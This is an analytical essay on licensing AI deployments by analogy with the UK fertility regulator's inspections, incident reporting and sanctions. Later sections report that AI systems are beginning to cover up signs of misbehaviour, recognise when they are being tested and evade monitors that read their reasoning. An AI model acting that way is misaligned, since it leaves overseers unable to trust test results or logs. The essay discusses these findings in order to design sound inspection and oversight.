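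The exclusions need careful drafting. A ban on making any microbe resistant to an antibiotic, for example, would stop a lot of ordinary work, because biologists routinely add a resistance gene to harmless bacteria to tell which cells have taken up a new piece of DNA. Someone who knows the work would have to write this part of the licence, which is one reason to have a specialist regulator write it instead of Parliament.

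The two tests in fertility law are also useful here. Using the model to plan protein experiments is clearly desirable, since it saves time and the experiments are harmless. If the model would also run the robots all night with nobody approving the plans, the regulator could apply the stricter research test and ask whether the project needs that much autonomy. The project probably does not need it if a biologist could approve the night's plans before going home.

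Fertility law is less useful as a guide to handling model versions. Suppose the developer releases a new version in March and will withdraw the old one in June. The laboratory could keep a fixed set of 200 test requests, including 40 disguised requests for work the licence excludes. If the new version refuses at least as many of the 40 as the old one, and does the other 160 tasks at least as well, the responsible person informs the regulator and makes the switch. Otherwise the laboratory needs fresh approval. This works only if the developer keeps the old version running for long enough, so the licence should require a contract that guarantees, say, 90 days' notice of withdrawal.

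The incident rule follows the definition in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, under which any mix-up of eggs, sperm or embryos is a serious adverse event, whether or not it harms anyone. If a technician mislabelled a tube and the model planned an experiment for the wrong strain of yeast, the terms in the table would not require the laboratory to report it, because a person approved the plan and the work was harmless. A regulator that copied the fertility definition more closely would want it reported, because the next mislabelled tube might contain something harmful, and the same mistake at five laboratories would suggest a fault in the software.

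A client could still get round the exclusions by dividing a forbidden project among several laboratories, each of which saw only a harmless part, and no inspector at a single site would notice. The HFEA requires clinics to report the treatments they provide and the children born as a result, which gives it a national record of licensed treatment. An AI regulator could similarly collect a summary of each laboratory's projects and check whether any of them together made up a forbidden one, although clients would worry about their trade secrets.

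### A chatbot has no clinic

Most of these terms work because the laboratory has an entrance, a staff list and a fixed set of robots. A chatbot that serves millions of people has none of these in any useful sense. Its users are at home or at work, the model may run in several countries, and the company's engineers may be somewhere else. A regulator would need a substitute for the premises.

A data centre is the most obvious candidate, because inspectors can enter it and a government can close it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposed power for ministers to order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. But one data centre may run thousands of unrelated services, and a chatbot company can often move its work to another data centre. Licensing the building would help guard against theft of a model but, as with the hospital's note-taking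 tool, would do little to control how the model is used.

A regulator could also attach the permission to the user's account. The company might check a customer's identity and then unlock a hazardous function, such as detailed help with finding security flaws, for that account alone. This resembles the laboratory's list of named staff. Identity checks would be excessive for most chatbot requests, such as asking for a recipe. People also share and sell logins, so the company would have to watch for unusual patterns of use.

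For the ordinary service, the closest equivalent to the clinic is probably the operator's control system, the software in which the company sets the chatbot's standing instructions, chooses its filters, connects it to other tools and stores its logs. An inspector could read the settings, send test requests and check what happened after past complaints. But the company can change all of this in minutes, even just before an inspection, which a clinic could not do with its laboratory. The licence would therefore have to require a permanent record of every change.

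Fertility law already does something similar for transport, which has no fixed place. When a courier carries frozen sperm, section 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* treats whoever controls the transport as distributing the sperm at the premises they control it from. Parliament could likewise treat a company as running its chatbot at the place where it controls the settings. That would give inspectors an address only if the company had to keep such a place in Britain.

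### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 calculations, and would have to explain how it would reduce the risks and shut down a system that became too dangerous. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform at least 10^17 calculations a second, the same threshold as in ControlAI's American plan, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence.

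The compute licence would cover many data centres that could not realistically train a frontier model alone. A data centre that only just needed this licence would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to do enough calculations to require a training licence, even running at full speed throughout. To finish in 100 days, it would need to be almost 12 times as fast. Covering smaller data centres makes some sense as a precaution, because a developer could spread one training run over several of them, but many companies would have to check their customers to catch a few such developers.

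The compute licence is the closest to an HFEA licence in that it attaches to a place and has continuing conditions. The training licence covers an activity, as an embryo research licence does. ControlAI does not propose a named individual like the Person Responsible for any of the three licences. Its regulator would be the government's AI Security Institute, with new legal powers and advice from scientists. The plan has no equivalent of the HFEA's majority of members from outside the field.

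The imaginary biology laboratory shows what the scheme would leave out. The laboratory trains no models and owns no large data centre, so the only licence that might apply is the one for applications. Approval would be automatic unless connecting a model to robots counts as making it significantly more capable. This is unclear, because the model knows no more biology than before but can now carry out experiments. If the connection does not count, the laboratory would get permission without anyone asking which microbes it keeps or who can log in. If it does, the regulator would still need something like the terms in the table to decide what to allow.

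ControlAI also wants outright bans, which would apply even to models below the thresholds, and its recent work concentrates on these. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI in Britain. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

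Bans of this kind have a precedent in the embryo rules, but they would be much harder to apply. An inspector can check the 14-day limit by comparing two dates in a laboratory's records. ControlAI's plan would forbid any system to "surpass human intelligence in general tasks", and people could argue for years about whether a particular model had done so. It would also stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, so unless the regulator defined this ban narrowly, it would outlaw ordinary work.

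## What inspectors check, find and miss

The HFEA checks whether clinics keep to their licences mainly by inspecting them. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) describes the process in six steps. An inspector first reads what the regulator already holds on a clinic, including feedback from patients, and plans the inspection around it. The inspector then visits the clinic, gives the staff some initial feedback at the end of the visit, and writes a report. A separate licensing committee decides what to do about the report, and the HFEA publishes the report and the decision on its website.

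The HFEA states in its 2025–26 annual report that it inspected all licensed clinics as required, which means a visit at least every two years. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors have combined these visits with a desk review of documents and data. They can read a clinic's written procedure for labelling dishes from an office, but they have to visit the laboratory to see whether the embryologists follow it.

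Inspectors have clinical or scientific backgrounds, and each oversees a group of clinics. An inspector who knows a clinic well is more likely to notice changes, but may also be more willing to accept excuses. Inspectors leave leaflets telling staff how to report concerns in confidence. These reports matter because staff see the clinic all year, while an inspection lasts only a day or so.

A new clinic gets an initial inspection that covers every requirement. A renewal inspection is just as thorough and usually happens every four years. About halfway between renewals, inspectors make a shorter interim visit, normally without warning, to check a few set themes and any earlier problems. The HFEA can also focus an interim visit on one concern, such as a serious incident or a whistleblower's allegation.

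Inspectors grade each breach, or "non-compliance", as critical, major or "other". A critical breach poses a significant risk of harm to a patient, donor, embryo or future child, or falls significantly short of the law. For example, a clinic may have too few suitable staff for the licensed work. A major breach poses an indirect risk. The HFEA's example is a clinic that keeps embryos in storage after the patients' consent has expired. Any lesser departure from the law or good practice counts as "other".

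### What inspectors found in 2024/25

In the year to March 2025 the HFEA carried out 88 inspections: 3 initial, 24 renewal, 55 interim and 6 additional ones for changes to clinics' premises. It announced one interim visit and gave short notice of another. Five more were unannounced and had a particular focus. Inspectors found 131 non-compliances, of which 6 were critical, 63 major and 62 other.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
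|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 104 | 88 |
| Non-compliances | 226 | 131 |
| Critical non-compliances | 6 | 6 |
| Non-compliances per inspection | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Incidents that clinics reported | 581 | 792 |
| Grade A incidents | 1 | 0 |
| Grade B incidents | 202 | 224 |
| Grade C incidents | 289 | 443 |

The HFEA attributes the fall in non-compliances "in large part" to fewer inspections, but that accounts for only a little over a third of it. At the previous year's rate, 88 inspections would have found about 191 non-compliances, 35 fewer than in 2023/24. Inspectors found 60 fewer than that. The rest of the fall may be because clinics improved, inspectors became more lenient, or a larger share of visits were short interim ones, which left less time to find problems. The number of critical non-compliances did not fall, although six a year is too few to support much of a conclusion.

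The HFEA's average of 2.2 breaches per clinic with breaches also looks wrong. The HFEA reports that 21 of the treatment and storage clinics it inspected, or 35 per cent, had no breaches, which implies that it inspected about 60. The other 39 would then have had 131 breaches, or 3.4 each. Dividing 131 by all 60 clinics gives 2.2. If that is how the HFEA calculated its average, the breaches are more concentrated in certain clinics than the average suggests.

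In the HFEA's survey after inspections, 75 per cent of respondents agreed that the findings in their report were accurate and clearly presented. The other quarter did not, though a clinic with a bad report has an obvious reason to dispute it.

### Why these figures do not measure safety

Between inspections, clinics must report incidents to the HFEA. Grade A means severe harm to one person or major harm to many, grade B means serious harm to one or moderate harm to many, and grade C means minor harm. Clinics also report near misses, which harmed nobody but could have. The 792 reports for 2024/25 included 68 near misses and 57 reports that the HFEA had not yet graded or confirmed.

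This is about 8 incidents for every 1,000 cycles of treatment or storage. Many were minor, such as a letter sent to the wrong person, but clinics also reported 68 severe or critical cases of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a reaction to fertility drugs in which the ovaries become very large and painful. There were no grade A incidents, compared with one the year before. That year, the HFEA suspended the licence of the Homerton clinic in London after a grade A incident and two grade B incidents, according to BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident*.

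Incident reports rose by 36 per cent in a year. The HFEA welcomes the increase and suspects that serious incidents at two clinics in 2023/24 made other clinics report more diligently. The figures mostly fit that explanation, since minor incidents, which a clinic can most easily leave out, rose by 53 per cent and grade B incidents by only 11 per cent. But minor incidents in laboratory work more than doubled, and it is hard to tell from a count of reports whether embryologists were making more mistakes or reporting a larger share of them.

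The same uncertainty affects comparisons between clinics. In 2024/25, 42 clinics reported no incidents. Some may have had none, particularly as 34 of the 141 licensed establishments only store material or do research. Others may have failed to notice their mistakes, which would give them a cleaner record than a careful clinic that writes everything down. The HFEA warns that a clinic with no reports is not necessarily safer.

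Self-reporting can also fail when a clinic knows what has happened. An embryo mix-up in Hong Kong went undisclosed for weeks in 2026, according to *IVF embryo mix-up undisclosed for weeks sparks calls for 24-hour reporting rule* (Lam, 2026). A deadline would reduce delays, but only if the clinic decides to report.

Patients provide a partial check, because they can judge whether the staff were kind and the bills correct but cannot see whether someone left their embryos out of the incubator for too long. About 2,500 patients, roughly 5 per cent of those who had treatment or stored eggs or embryos, left feedback through the HFEA's website, and 84 per cent of these would probably recommend their clinic. Another 56 complained to the HFEA, which has no statutory duty to investigate complaints and looks into them only if they suggest a breach of the law, the licence or the Code of Practice.

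The regulator's own counts can be wrong. The HFEA first reported 67 cases of severe ovarian hyperstimulation, none of them in egg donors. It then found in an internal review that it had missed a case in a donor, and published the correction in April 2026.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can compare licensed clinics with unlicensed ones. IVF without a licence is a crime in Britain, so no clinic can lawfully do the same work without inspections. A rate of 8 incidents per 1,000 cycles might have been 9 or 30 without the HFEA. Foreign clinics are a poor substitute because their countries define and record incidents differently.

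A government that licensed AI deployments could collect better evidence, because organisations are already using AI without a licence. It could require hospitals to report incidents with AI diagnostic tools for a year or two before licensing began, then introduce licences in some regions earlier than in others. If incidents fell faster in the licensed regions, that would be some evidence that licensing worked. The comparison would be rough, since a licence might also make hospitals report more incidents, but the HFEA has no comparison of this kind.

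### The missing consent forms

The most serious known failure of HFEA inspection concerned paperwork. When an unmarried couple have a child with donor sperm, the woman's partner becomes a legal parent only if both of them consent in writing before the treatment. This rule, from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, has applied since April 2009. The HFEA told clinics to use two consent forms, WP for the woman and PP for her partner.

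The problem emerged when two women who had had children through a fertility clinic separated, and one went to court over where the children would live. In 2013 Mr Justice Cobb found that the clinic had not followed the rules on consent, information and counselling before the treatment, and that she was therefore not the children's legal parent.

The HFEA then required all 109 licensed clinics to audit their records, and 51 of them found anomalies. Some forms were missing or incomplete. Some patients had filled in the wrong form or signed after treatment had begun, and some files had no evidence that the clinic had offered counselling. These figures come from the High Court's 2015 judgment in *A and Others*, as quoted in *IVF and declarations of paternity*, a post on the family-law blog Suesspicious Minds. At St Bartholomew's Hospital (Barts) in London, legal parenthood was in doubt for 13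 of the 184 patients treated with donor sperm since April 2009. In September 2015 the HFEA told the court of a further 75 cases.

A judgment by Mrs Justice Theis (2015) describes how one of the Barts forms went missing. In October 2012 a couple met a fertility nurse to sign the papers for donor insemination. The nurse then signed one of the hospital's own forms to confirm that they had completed forms WP and PP. She usually slid signed documents into a pocket at the back of the patient's file, often while the file was still in the cabinet. The hospital's audit a year later found form WP but not form PP. The couple learned of this in February 2014, when their daughter was six months old.

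Theis decided that the man had probably signed the form and the hospital had lost it, so he was the girl's father. The law made him a father only if the treatment took place under a licence, and keeping proper records was a condition of that licence. If losing the form had invalidated the licence, he would have lost his legal status because of the hospital's mistake, but Theis held that the licence remained valid. Anyone who drafts a licence for AI should watch for the same risk, that the penalty for an operator's breach falls on the people the condition was meant to protect.

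Sir James Munby, then the head of the family courts in England and Wales, gave the judgment in *A and Others* that September. He described "widespread incompetence across the sector" on a scale that called into question either the HFEA's regulation or the extent of its powers. Later he more bluntly called the failings systemic and "ultimately, the responsibility of senior management and the HFEA". The UK Human Rights Blog headline *“Widespread incompetence” of fertility regulator and clinics* (2015) also attributes incompetence to the regulator. That goes a little further than Munby did, because he left open whether the HFEA had used its powers badly or had too few of them.

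He suggested that the HFEA warn clinics about the legal consequences in stark language, with capital letters and red ink if necessary. He also suggested that one member of staff check each form before treatment, and that someone outside the clinical team then check it again, as carefully as a lawyer would check a contract for the sale of a house.

The courts repaired most of the damage in the cases that reached them. Munby ruled that a judge could accept spoken evidence that a lost form had once existed and could correct obvious mistakes in a surviving one. In *Re the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 (Case G)* (Munby, 2016), two women having twins had paid their clinic more than £15,000, but each had signed the form meant for the other, apparently because the partner had supplied the eggs and this confused the clinic. Munby swapped the text of the forms and declared the partner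 a parent. In a later judgment that Suesspicious Minds quotes, he said he had ruled in 35 such cases.

The clinics had also wrongly believed that the only remedy for a partner in this position was to adopt the child. Munby's impression, in another judgment on the Suesspicious Minds blog, was that the HFEA had shared this belief. Several parents had asked him why they should have to adopt their own children.

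Between April 2009 and the audits, the two-year rule should have brought inspectors to a typical clinic at least twice. Anyone who opened the right file and knew what to look for could have seen that a form was missing. Sampling partly explains why inspectors missed the faults. If an inspector had picked 10 of the 184 Barts files at random, the chance of missing all 13 doubtful cases would have been a little under half. With 30 files it would still have been about one in ten. An inspector who did find a missing form might also have taken it for an isolated slip, although dozens of clinics were making the same kind of mistake.

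The audit worked because every file in the country was checked for the same precise question, but it relied on clinics to check themselves. Munby praised Barts for being open about its failings but said other clinics seemed "more coy", and he endorsed a colleague's criticism of how one clinic had treated a family after its mistake came out.

### The 2023 review

The HFEA has since changed its inspections to combine desk reviews with visits. The government's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* reported in 2023 that the Government Internal Audit Agency had given this method its highest rating, "effective". Clinics mostly liked it, although some complained that inspections took too long and that the visit repeated questions from the desk review.

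An audit of this kind can establish that the HFEA has a sound procedure and follows it, but cannot easily reveal failures of detection like those the consent forms had exposed. The review also noted that the law limits how far the HFEA can concentrate on its worst clinics, because the two-year rule covers even the best. It called on the HFEA to make better use of the treatment data it collects to identify where the risks lie.

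The fall in multiple births is better evidence that the HFEA has made patients safer. Twins and triplets are riskier for mothers and babies, and clinics used to cause many of these births by transferring several embryos at once. The review credits the HFEA with notable success in reducing the number by revising the Code of Practice and working with the medical profession to persuade doctors and patients that extra embryos added little to the chance of a birth. Multiple births were also an outcome that the HFEA could track, since anyone could count them and clinics had little room to redefine them. Inspections may have helped, but the review credits the Code and the persuasion.

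### What an inspector could examine in an AI deployment

An inspector of AI could copy the HFEA's six steps with little change. Deciding what to look at is difficult, because AI has no physical equivalent of an incubator to examine. At a hospital that uses a model to read chest scans and has a radiologist confirm each result, most of what the inspector needs would be in five kinds of record.

The logs should show each scan the model analysed, its output and what the radiologist did next. The list of people with access should match the current staff, and inspectors can easily spot an account that is still active six months after its owner left. A record of versions would show whether the hospital changed the model without repeating its tests. Checking for such changes matters more for AI than for fertility treatment. If the supplier updates the model every three months, there will be eight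 updates in the two years between compulsory visits.

Overrides, where a radiologist rejects the model's answer, are probably the most informative record and the easiest to misread. Suppose the radiologists changed 60 of 2,000 results in January and only 6 of 2,000 in June. The model may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped looking. If the average logged time per scan fell from 90 seconds to 15, the second explanation becomes more likely. The inspector could find out by having the hospital mix in 20 old scans that the model is known to get wrong and counting how many the radiologists correct.

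The fifth record is the file of incidents and near misses. The inspector could compare this file with the logs, an advantage the HFEA does not have. If the logs contain 15 cases in which a radiologist caught a cancer that the model had missed, and the incident file contains none, the hospital is not reporting near misses.

Software could also check every record instead of a sample. At Barts, somebody had to open 184 paper files. A program could search two million log entries every night for results that no radiologist had confirmed, without waiting for an inspection. If several hospitals kept their logs in the same format, the regulator could ask them all the same question at once, as the HFEA did after the 2013 judgment.

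A complete log can still be wrong. The Barts nurse had signed a statement that both consent forms were complete, but one of them was missing. Similarly, an entry marked "approved" shows only that someone clicked a button. The inspector would still have to find out whether that person had read what they were approving, so it would be worth spending part of the visit watching a radiologist work.

Inspectors of advanced AI would also face a problem that fertility inspectors don't, because models that act on their own may be able to alter the evidence. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect the tools that record what an AI system does as carefully as they protect critical security systems. A licence could forbid giving any model permission to edit or delete its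 own logs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes something close to an outside inspection of an AI developer. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

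METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought the true figure could easily be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a safety assessment is not meant to show developers how to speed up AI research. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them,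 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The access was still valuable, because it let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than a doubling. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 times, and the company added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one.

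In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been given this kind of access before, when it reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by another of the company's models earlier in the year (METR, 2026).

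METR's work differs from an HFEA inspection mainly in who sets the terms. METR was at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a clinic that shuts out an HFEA inspector risks its licence. Anthropic could decide what the public would read, but the HFEA publishes its own inspection reports, and a clinic can object to a finding but cannot delete it. METR also had no power to make Anthropic act on METR's conclusions.

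A licensing law could keep what was useful in METR's arrangement and change those terms. Inspectors would have the right to see everything relevant, and the regulator, instead of the company, would decide what was too sensitive to publish. Some evidence would stay secret under any sensible rule, so the public would still have to take a lot on trust. But a second group of experts with the same access could check the inspectors' reasoning, much as the HFEA's licensing committee reviews a report that its members did not write.

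METR also studied a developer's research, which is much harder to examine than a hospital's use of a finished product. Inspecting the scan-reading tool would not take 27 weeks of one person's time or require any of Anthropic's research secrets, and most of the evidence would belong to the hospital.

### Models that recognise a test

People behave better when an inspector is watching, which is why the HFEA makes its interim visits without warning. An AI model may also behave better when it is being tested. OpenAI described its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in a system card, which reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

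A model might detect that a test scenario is artificial and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But the person reading the results can no longer be sure of this, so good scores become weaker evidence of good conduct. A surprise visit to the operator's office does not solve the problem, because the model is responding to clues in the request itself. For example, an invented company with a password left suspiciously easy to find may be enough to reveal the test.

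Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers found that the cars emitted more on ordinary roads by measuring them there.

Records of ordinary operation serve the same purpose for a deployment. They show what the model did when the patients and the consequences were real. An inspector could also use them to improve the tests, by replaying real requests from last month, with the names removed, instead of inventing some. The model might still distinguish the test from real use if, for example, the hospital's other software did not respond as usual, but it would have fewer clues.

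Ordinary records are also much more plentiful, which matters when failures are rare. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a one in ten chance of catching it. A service that handles a million requests a month will produce about 100 such mistakes each month.

Someone still has to recognise the model's mistakes, because a log doesn't come with correct answers as a test does. In the log, a missed tumour looks the same as a healthy scan until the patient returns with symptoms, perhaps two years later. The hospital would need to link the model's readings to later diagnoses, as the HFEA links treatments to births in its national register. Patients' records are also private, so the law would have to settle who could see them and for what purpose.

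Ordinary records also do not show what a model could do if someone asked. A hospital's logs will contain no requests for help with a biological weapon, so an inspector has to test whether the model would provide it. But for work the licence permits, the inspector can compare test results with the records. If the model follows the hospital's rules in 99 per cent of test cases and 90 per cent of real ones, either the tests are too easy or the model can distinguish them from real work. The hospital should not renew its contract until the supplier has found out which.

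## Sanctions: what the fertility regulator can do when a clinic breaks the rules

When inspectors find a breach, the HFEA usually starts by telling the clinic what to put right and by when. Its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* explains how inspectors decide whether to go further. They take the worst risk they found, score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, and multiply the two. They can then adjust the result for the clinic's behaviour. A clinic that apologised to patients without prompting would get a lower score than one that tried to mislead the inspector.

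The policy gives a missing parenthood consent form an impact score of 4. Many couples have had to go to court because of this kind of mistake. If the inspector thinks the mistake might happen again, its likelihood score is 3 and the total is 12. If the inspector is certain it will keep happening, the total is 20, which is enough to put the licence at risk.

| Risk score | Usual response | Licence the inspector would recommend |
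|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Advice, with a reasonable deadline | Four years |
| 5–9 | Closer scrutiny, such as extra audits, or a shorter deadline | Three or four years |
| 10–12 | Urgent action, such as a warning letter, an extra inspection or an independent review | Two years |
| 15–16 | Immediate action of the same kinds | One year |
| 20–25 | Refusal, suspension or revocation | None |

Much enforcement is informal. For example, a clinic can sign a voluntary undertaking to stop a certain kind of work, so the HFEA doesn't have to use its legal powers. Senior staff must review a case before inspectors recommend suspending or revoking a licence, and they usually expect the inspectors to have tried to resolve it with the Person Responsible first. Since September 2024 the HFEA has also publicised suspensions, revocations and added conditions through news releases and social media, which may worry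 a private clinic almost as much as the sanction itself.

Criminal law deals mainly with people who ignore the licensing system. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, someone who creates embryos without a licence, or knowingly gives false information to get one, can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is ten years for acts that no licence can authorise. If inspectors suspect a crime, the HFEA's chief executive decides, in consultation with its chair, whether to call in the police or ask a magistrate for a search warrant.

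### The threshold for formal action

In *Modernising fertility law*, its 2023 proposals for reform, the HFEA complains that it can suspend a licence or add conditions only if it has grounds to revoke the licence, or suspects that it has. It calls this "a very high bar" and warns that a bad clinic may therefore carry on for longer than it should.

The Act itself seems to set a lower bar. *Grant, revocation and suspension of licences* (2018) lists the grounds for revocation, which include any failure by the Person Responsible to carry out their legal duties. Those duties cover the licence conditions, so breaking a single condition arguably gives the HFEA grounds to revoke. Another provision, which doesn't mention revocation, lets the HFEA add a condition, and the enforcement policy lists new conditions among the mildest responses. A court might read the Act more strictly. But the HFEA's difficulty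 may be partly practical, because a clinic is likely to respond through its lawyers if a committee has to raise the possibility of revocation to ask for a modest change.

A clearer problem is that suspension is the only sanction the HFEA can enforce while a clinic contests it. The HFEA can suspend a licence immediately, for up to three months at a time. The clinic has 14 days to ask for a reconsideration but stays suspended in the meantime. If a clinic contests any other sanction, the HFEA must wait for the appeals process to finish, which can take many months. Suppose inspectors are worried only about how a clinic screens its sperm donors. A condition that stopped donor treatment would deal with the problem, but the clinic could delay it by appealing. Suspending the whole licence would take effect immediately, but it would also stop treatment for couples who don't need a donor.

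The HFEA also has no power to impose fines. It cannot put a new Person Responsible in charge of a clinic either, because only the licence holder can apply for a replacement. If the current Person Responsible is unsuitable, the HFEA can threaten to revoke the licence, but the clinic still chooses the successor.

### The suspension of Homerton

Homerton Fertility Centre, which belongs to a National Health Service (NHS) hospital in east London, had problems for years before the HFEA suspended it in 2024. Inspectors found two critical breaches in April 2021, in how staff counted swabs during surgery and how the clinic reported incidents, according to Shinkman's *UK Government Halts IVF at Clinic After Loss of Embryos*. Whistleblowers then complained about leadership, working conditions and unreported incidents, and a staff shortage closed the clinic for several months in 2022. Even so, BioNews'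 *Homerton Fertility Centre to start phased reopening after investigation* reports that in February 2023 the HFEA recommended a three-year licence without extra conditions.

Three incidents followed that year. In May, staff did not follow the correct procedure for freezing embryos. In October, fewer embryos than expected survived thawing. In December, staff thawed a straw, the thin tube that holds frozen embryos, and could not find the embryos that should have been inside. Altogether, 32 patients had embryos that did not survive or that the clinic could not trace, according to BBC News' *Fertility clinic to reopen after licence ban*. The clinic reported each incident to the HFEA immediately.

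The HFEA's Licence Committee met on 7 March 2024 and suspended the clinic's licence with immediate effect. A suspended licence has no legal force, so without other permission the clinic could not even have kept embryos frozen. The HFEA therefore issued a special direction. NHS North East London's *Homerton Healthcare Fertility Unit* (2024), a guide for family doctors (GPs), explains that the direction allowed patients already in treatment to finish it and the clinic to keep storing eggs, sperm and embryos.

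Other patients had to move to another clinic or wait. The hospital gave priority for transfers to people close to the NHS age limit of 42 and to those whose embryos had been lost. It sent cancer patients who wanted to preserve their fertility to Barts. The local NHS also agreed to relax the age limit for some existing patients, since a delay of a few months could otherwise have made them too old to qualify. About 120 people waiting for a booked first appointment had to get a new referral from their GP, according to NHS North East London's *Suspension of Homerton Healthcare Fertility Service* (2024).

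On 2 May the HFEA extended the suspension until August. The outside investigators the hospital had commissioned could not establish why the embryos in the December incident were missing. They also looked into the poor survival rate, and described the embryologists as being as methodical as their workload, numbers and experience allowed. The clinic made its staff work in pairs, checked their qualifications, tightened security, and updated its equipment and procedures.

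The HFEA allowed treatment to resume from 8 August, provided that the clinic had acted on the investigators' findings. It limited the number of treatments at first and promised an unannounced inspection within six months. The clinic did not reopen until 16 December, according to NHS North East London's *Homerton Fertility Centre has resumed services*. Inspectors made an unannounced visit in March 2025 and reported nothing that needed improvement, the hospital says in *Fertility Centre* (Homerton Healthcare, 2025).

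The HFEA could close the clinic in a day, but it did not decide to until ten months after the first incident and about three months after the last. It was slower still with iTrust Fertility Centre in Eastbourne. BioNews reports that the HFEA suspended the centre in January 2023, more than three years after an inspection first raised concerns and after whistleblowers had come forward five times. iTrust said it was shocked, since an inspector had recommended continuing its licence only the previous July. The HFEA's only fast sanction is also one of its harshest, so one would expect it to support clinics for long periods and then close them suddenly.

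The suspension also affected far more patients than the incidents had. Homerton had 869 patients in April 2024, or about 26 others for each one who had lost embryos. Some finished their treatment there, but the rest had to find another clinic or wait. All three incidents involved frozen embryos, so an early ban on freezing and thawing might have prevented the last one while other work continued. Such a ban would still have disrupted treatment, because IVF often produces more embryos than a doctor can safely transfer at once.

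### Clinics that fought back

The HFEA's stronger powers also carry legal risks. In January 2007 it obtained warrants and searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, a prominent IVF doctor, on the same day that the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast an investigation of them. Taranissi challenged the warrants in the High Court, which quashed them later that year. A regulator that loses such a case has usually spent a lot of money, and its staff may hesitate to seek another warrant, even when they have better evidence.

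Clinics can also win on appeal within the licensing system. The HFEA refused a licence to St Jude's, a clinic in Wolverhampton, after staff allegedly got a woman who was still sedated to agree to donate her eggs. The clinic appealed and kept its licence, according to the Express & Star's *Wolverhampton fertility clinic wins appeal over licence* (2015). The appeal may have corrected a mistake or may have let a bad clinic escape punishment. In either case, the HFEA had tried to shut the clinic, and when it lost, it could not impose a fine instead.

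A third dispute concerned a limit on multiple births that applied to all clinics. In 2008 about 24 per cent of IVF births in Britain were twins or triplets. The HFEA set a maximum rate for each clinic, planned to lower it in stages to 10 per cent, and made compliance a licence condition. Clinics brought a legal challenge against the condition, and in 2013 the HFEA decided to drop it but kept the 10 per cent target. The national rate kept falling, to about 10 per cent in 2017 and 6 per cent in 2019.

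The condition was probably unnecessary for most clinics, given how well persuasion was working. A sanction would mainly be useful against the clinics where persuasion failed. A national average can hide a few clinics with high rates. If 5 per cent of births took place at clinics with a multiple-birth rate of 25 per cent, and the rest at clinics with a rate of 5 per cent, the average would still be 6 per cent. The HFEA says that a small number of clinics do still have high rates, and that it has no power to tackle them directly.

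### The powers the HFEA wants

In 2023 the HFEA asked the government for three changes to its sanctions. It wanted to be able to take smaller steps earlier, without first showing grounds to revoke a licence. It also wanted the power to fine clinics. Its third request was for faster appeals, perhaps by removing the stage at which a clinic responds to a proposed decision, or by sending disputes to a tribunal.

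*Regulatory reform* (2022), an earlier HFEA discussion paper, gives more detail on possible smaller sanctions, such as suspending part of a clinic's service for a fixed period. The paper points to the Care Quality Commission, which can fine a hospital for unsafe care that causes avoidable harm, and can issue warning notices and fixed penalties.

Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation objected that wealthy clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business, or pass the cost on to patients. The HFEA replied that evidence from other sectors suggests fines are highly likely to improve compliance when regulators use them well. It wanted fines in addition to its existing powers, so a clinic that paid a fine but kept breaking the rules could still lose its licence.

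The reply is reasonable if the fines are large enough. Suppose a clinic saves £120,000 a year by leaving two embryologists' posts empty, and the HFEA has a one in four chance of finding out each year. A £200,000 fine would cost the clinic an average of £50,000 a year, less than it saves by breaking the rule. The fine would have to exceed £480,000 to make hiring the staff the less expensive choice, though an owner who cared about publicity might comply even if the fine were smaller.

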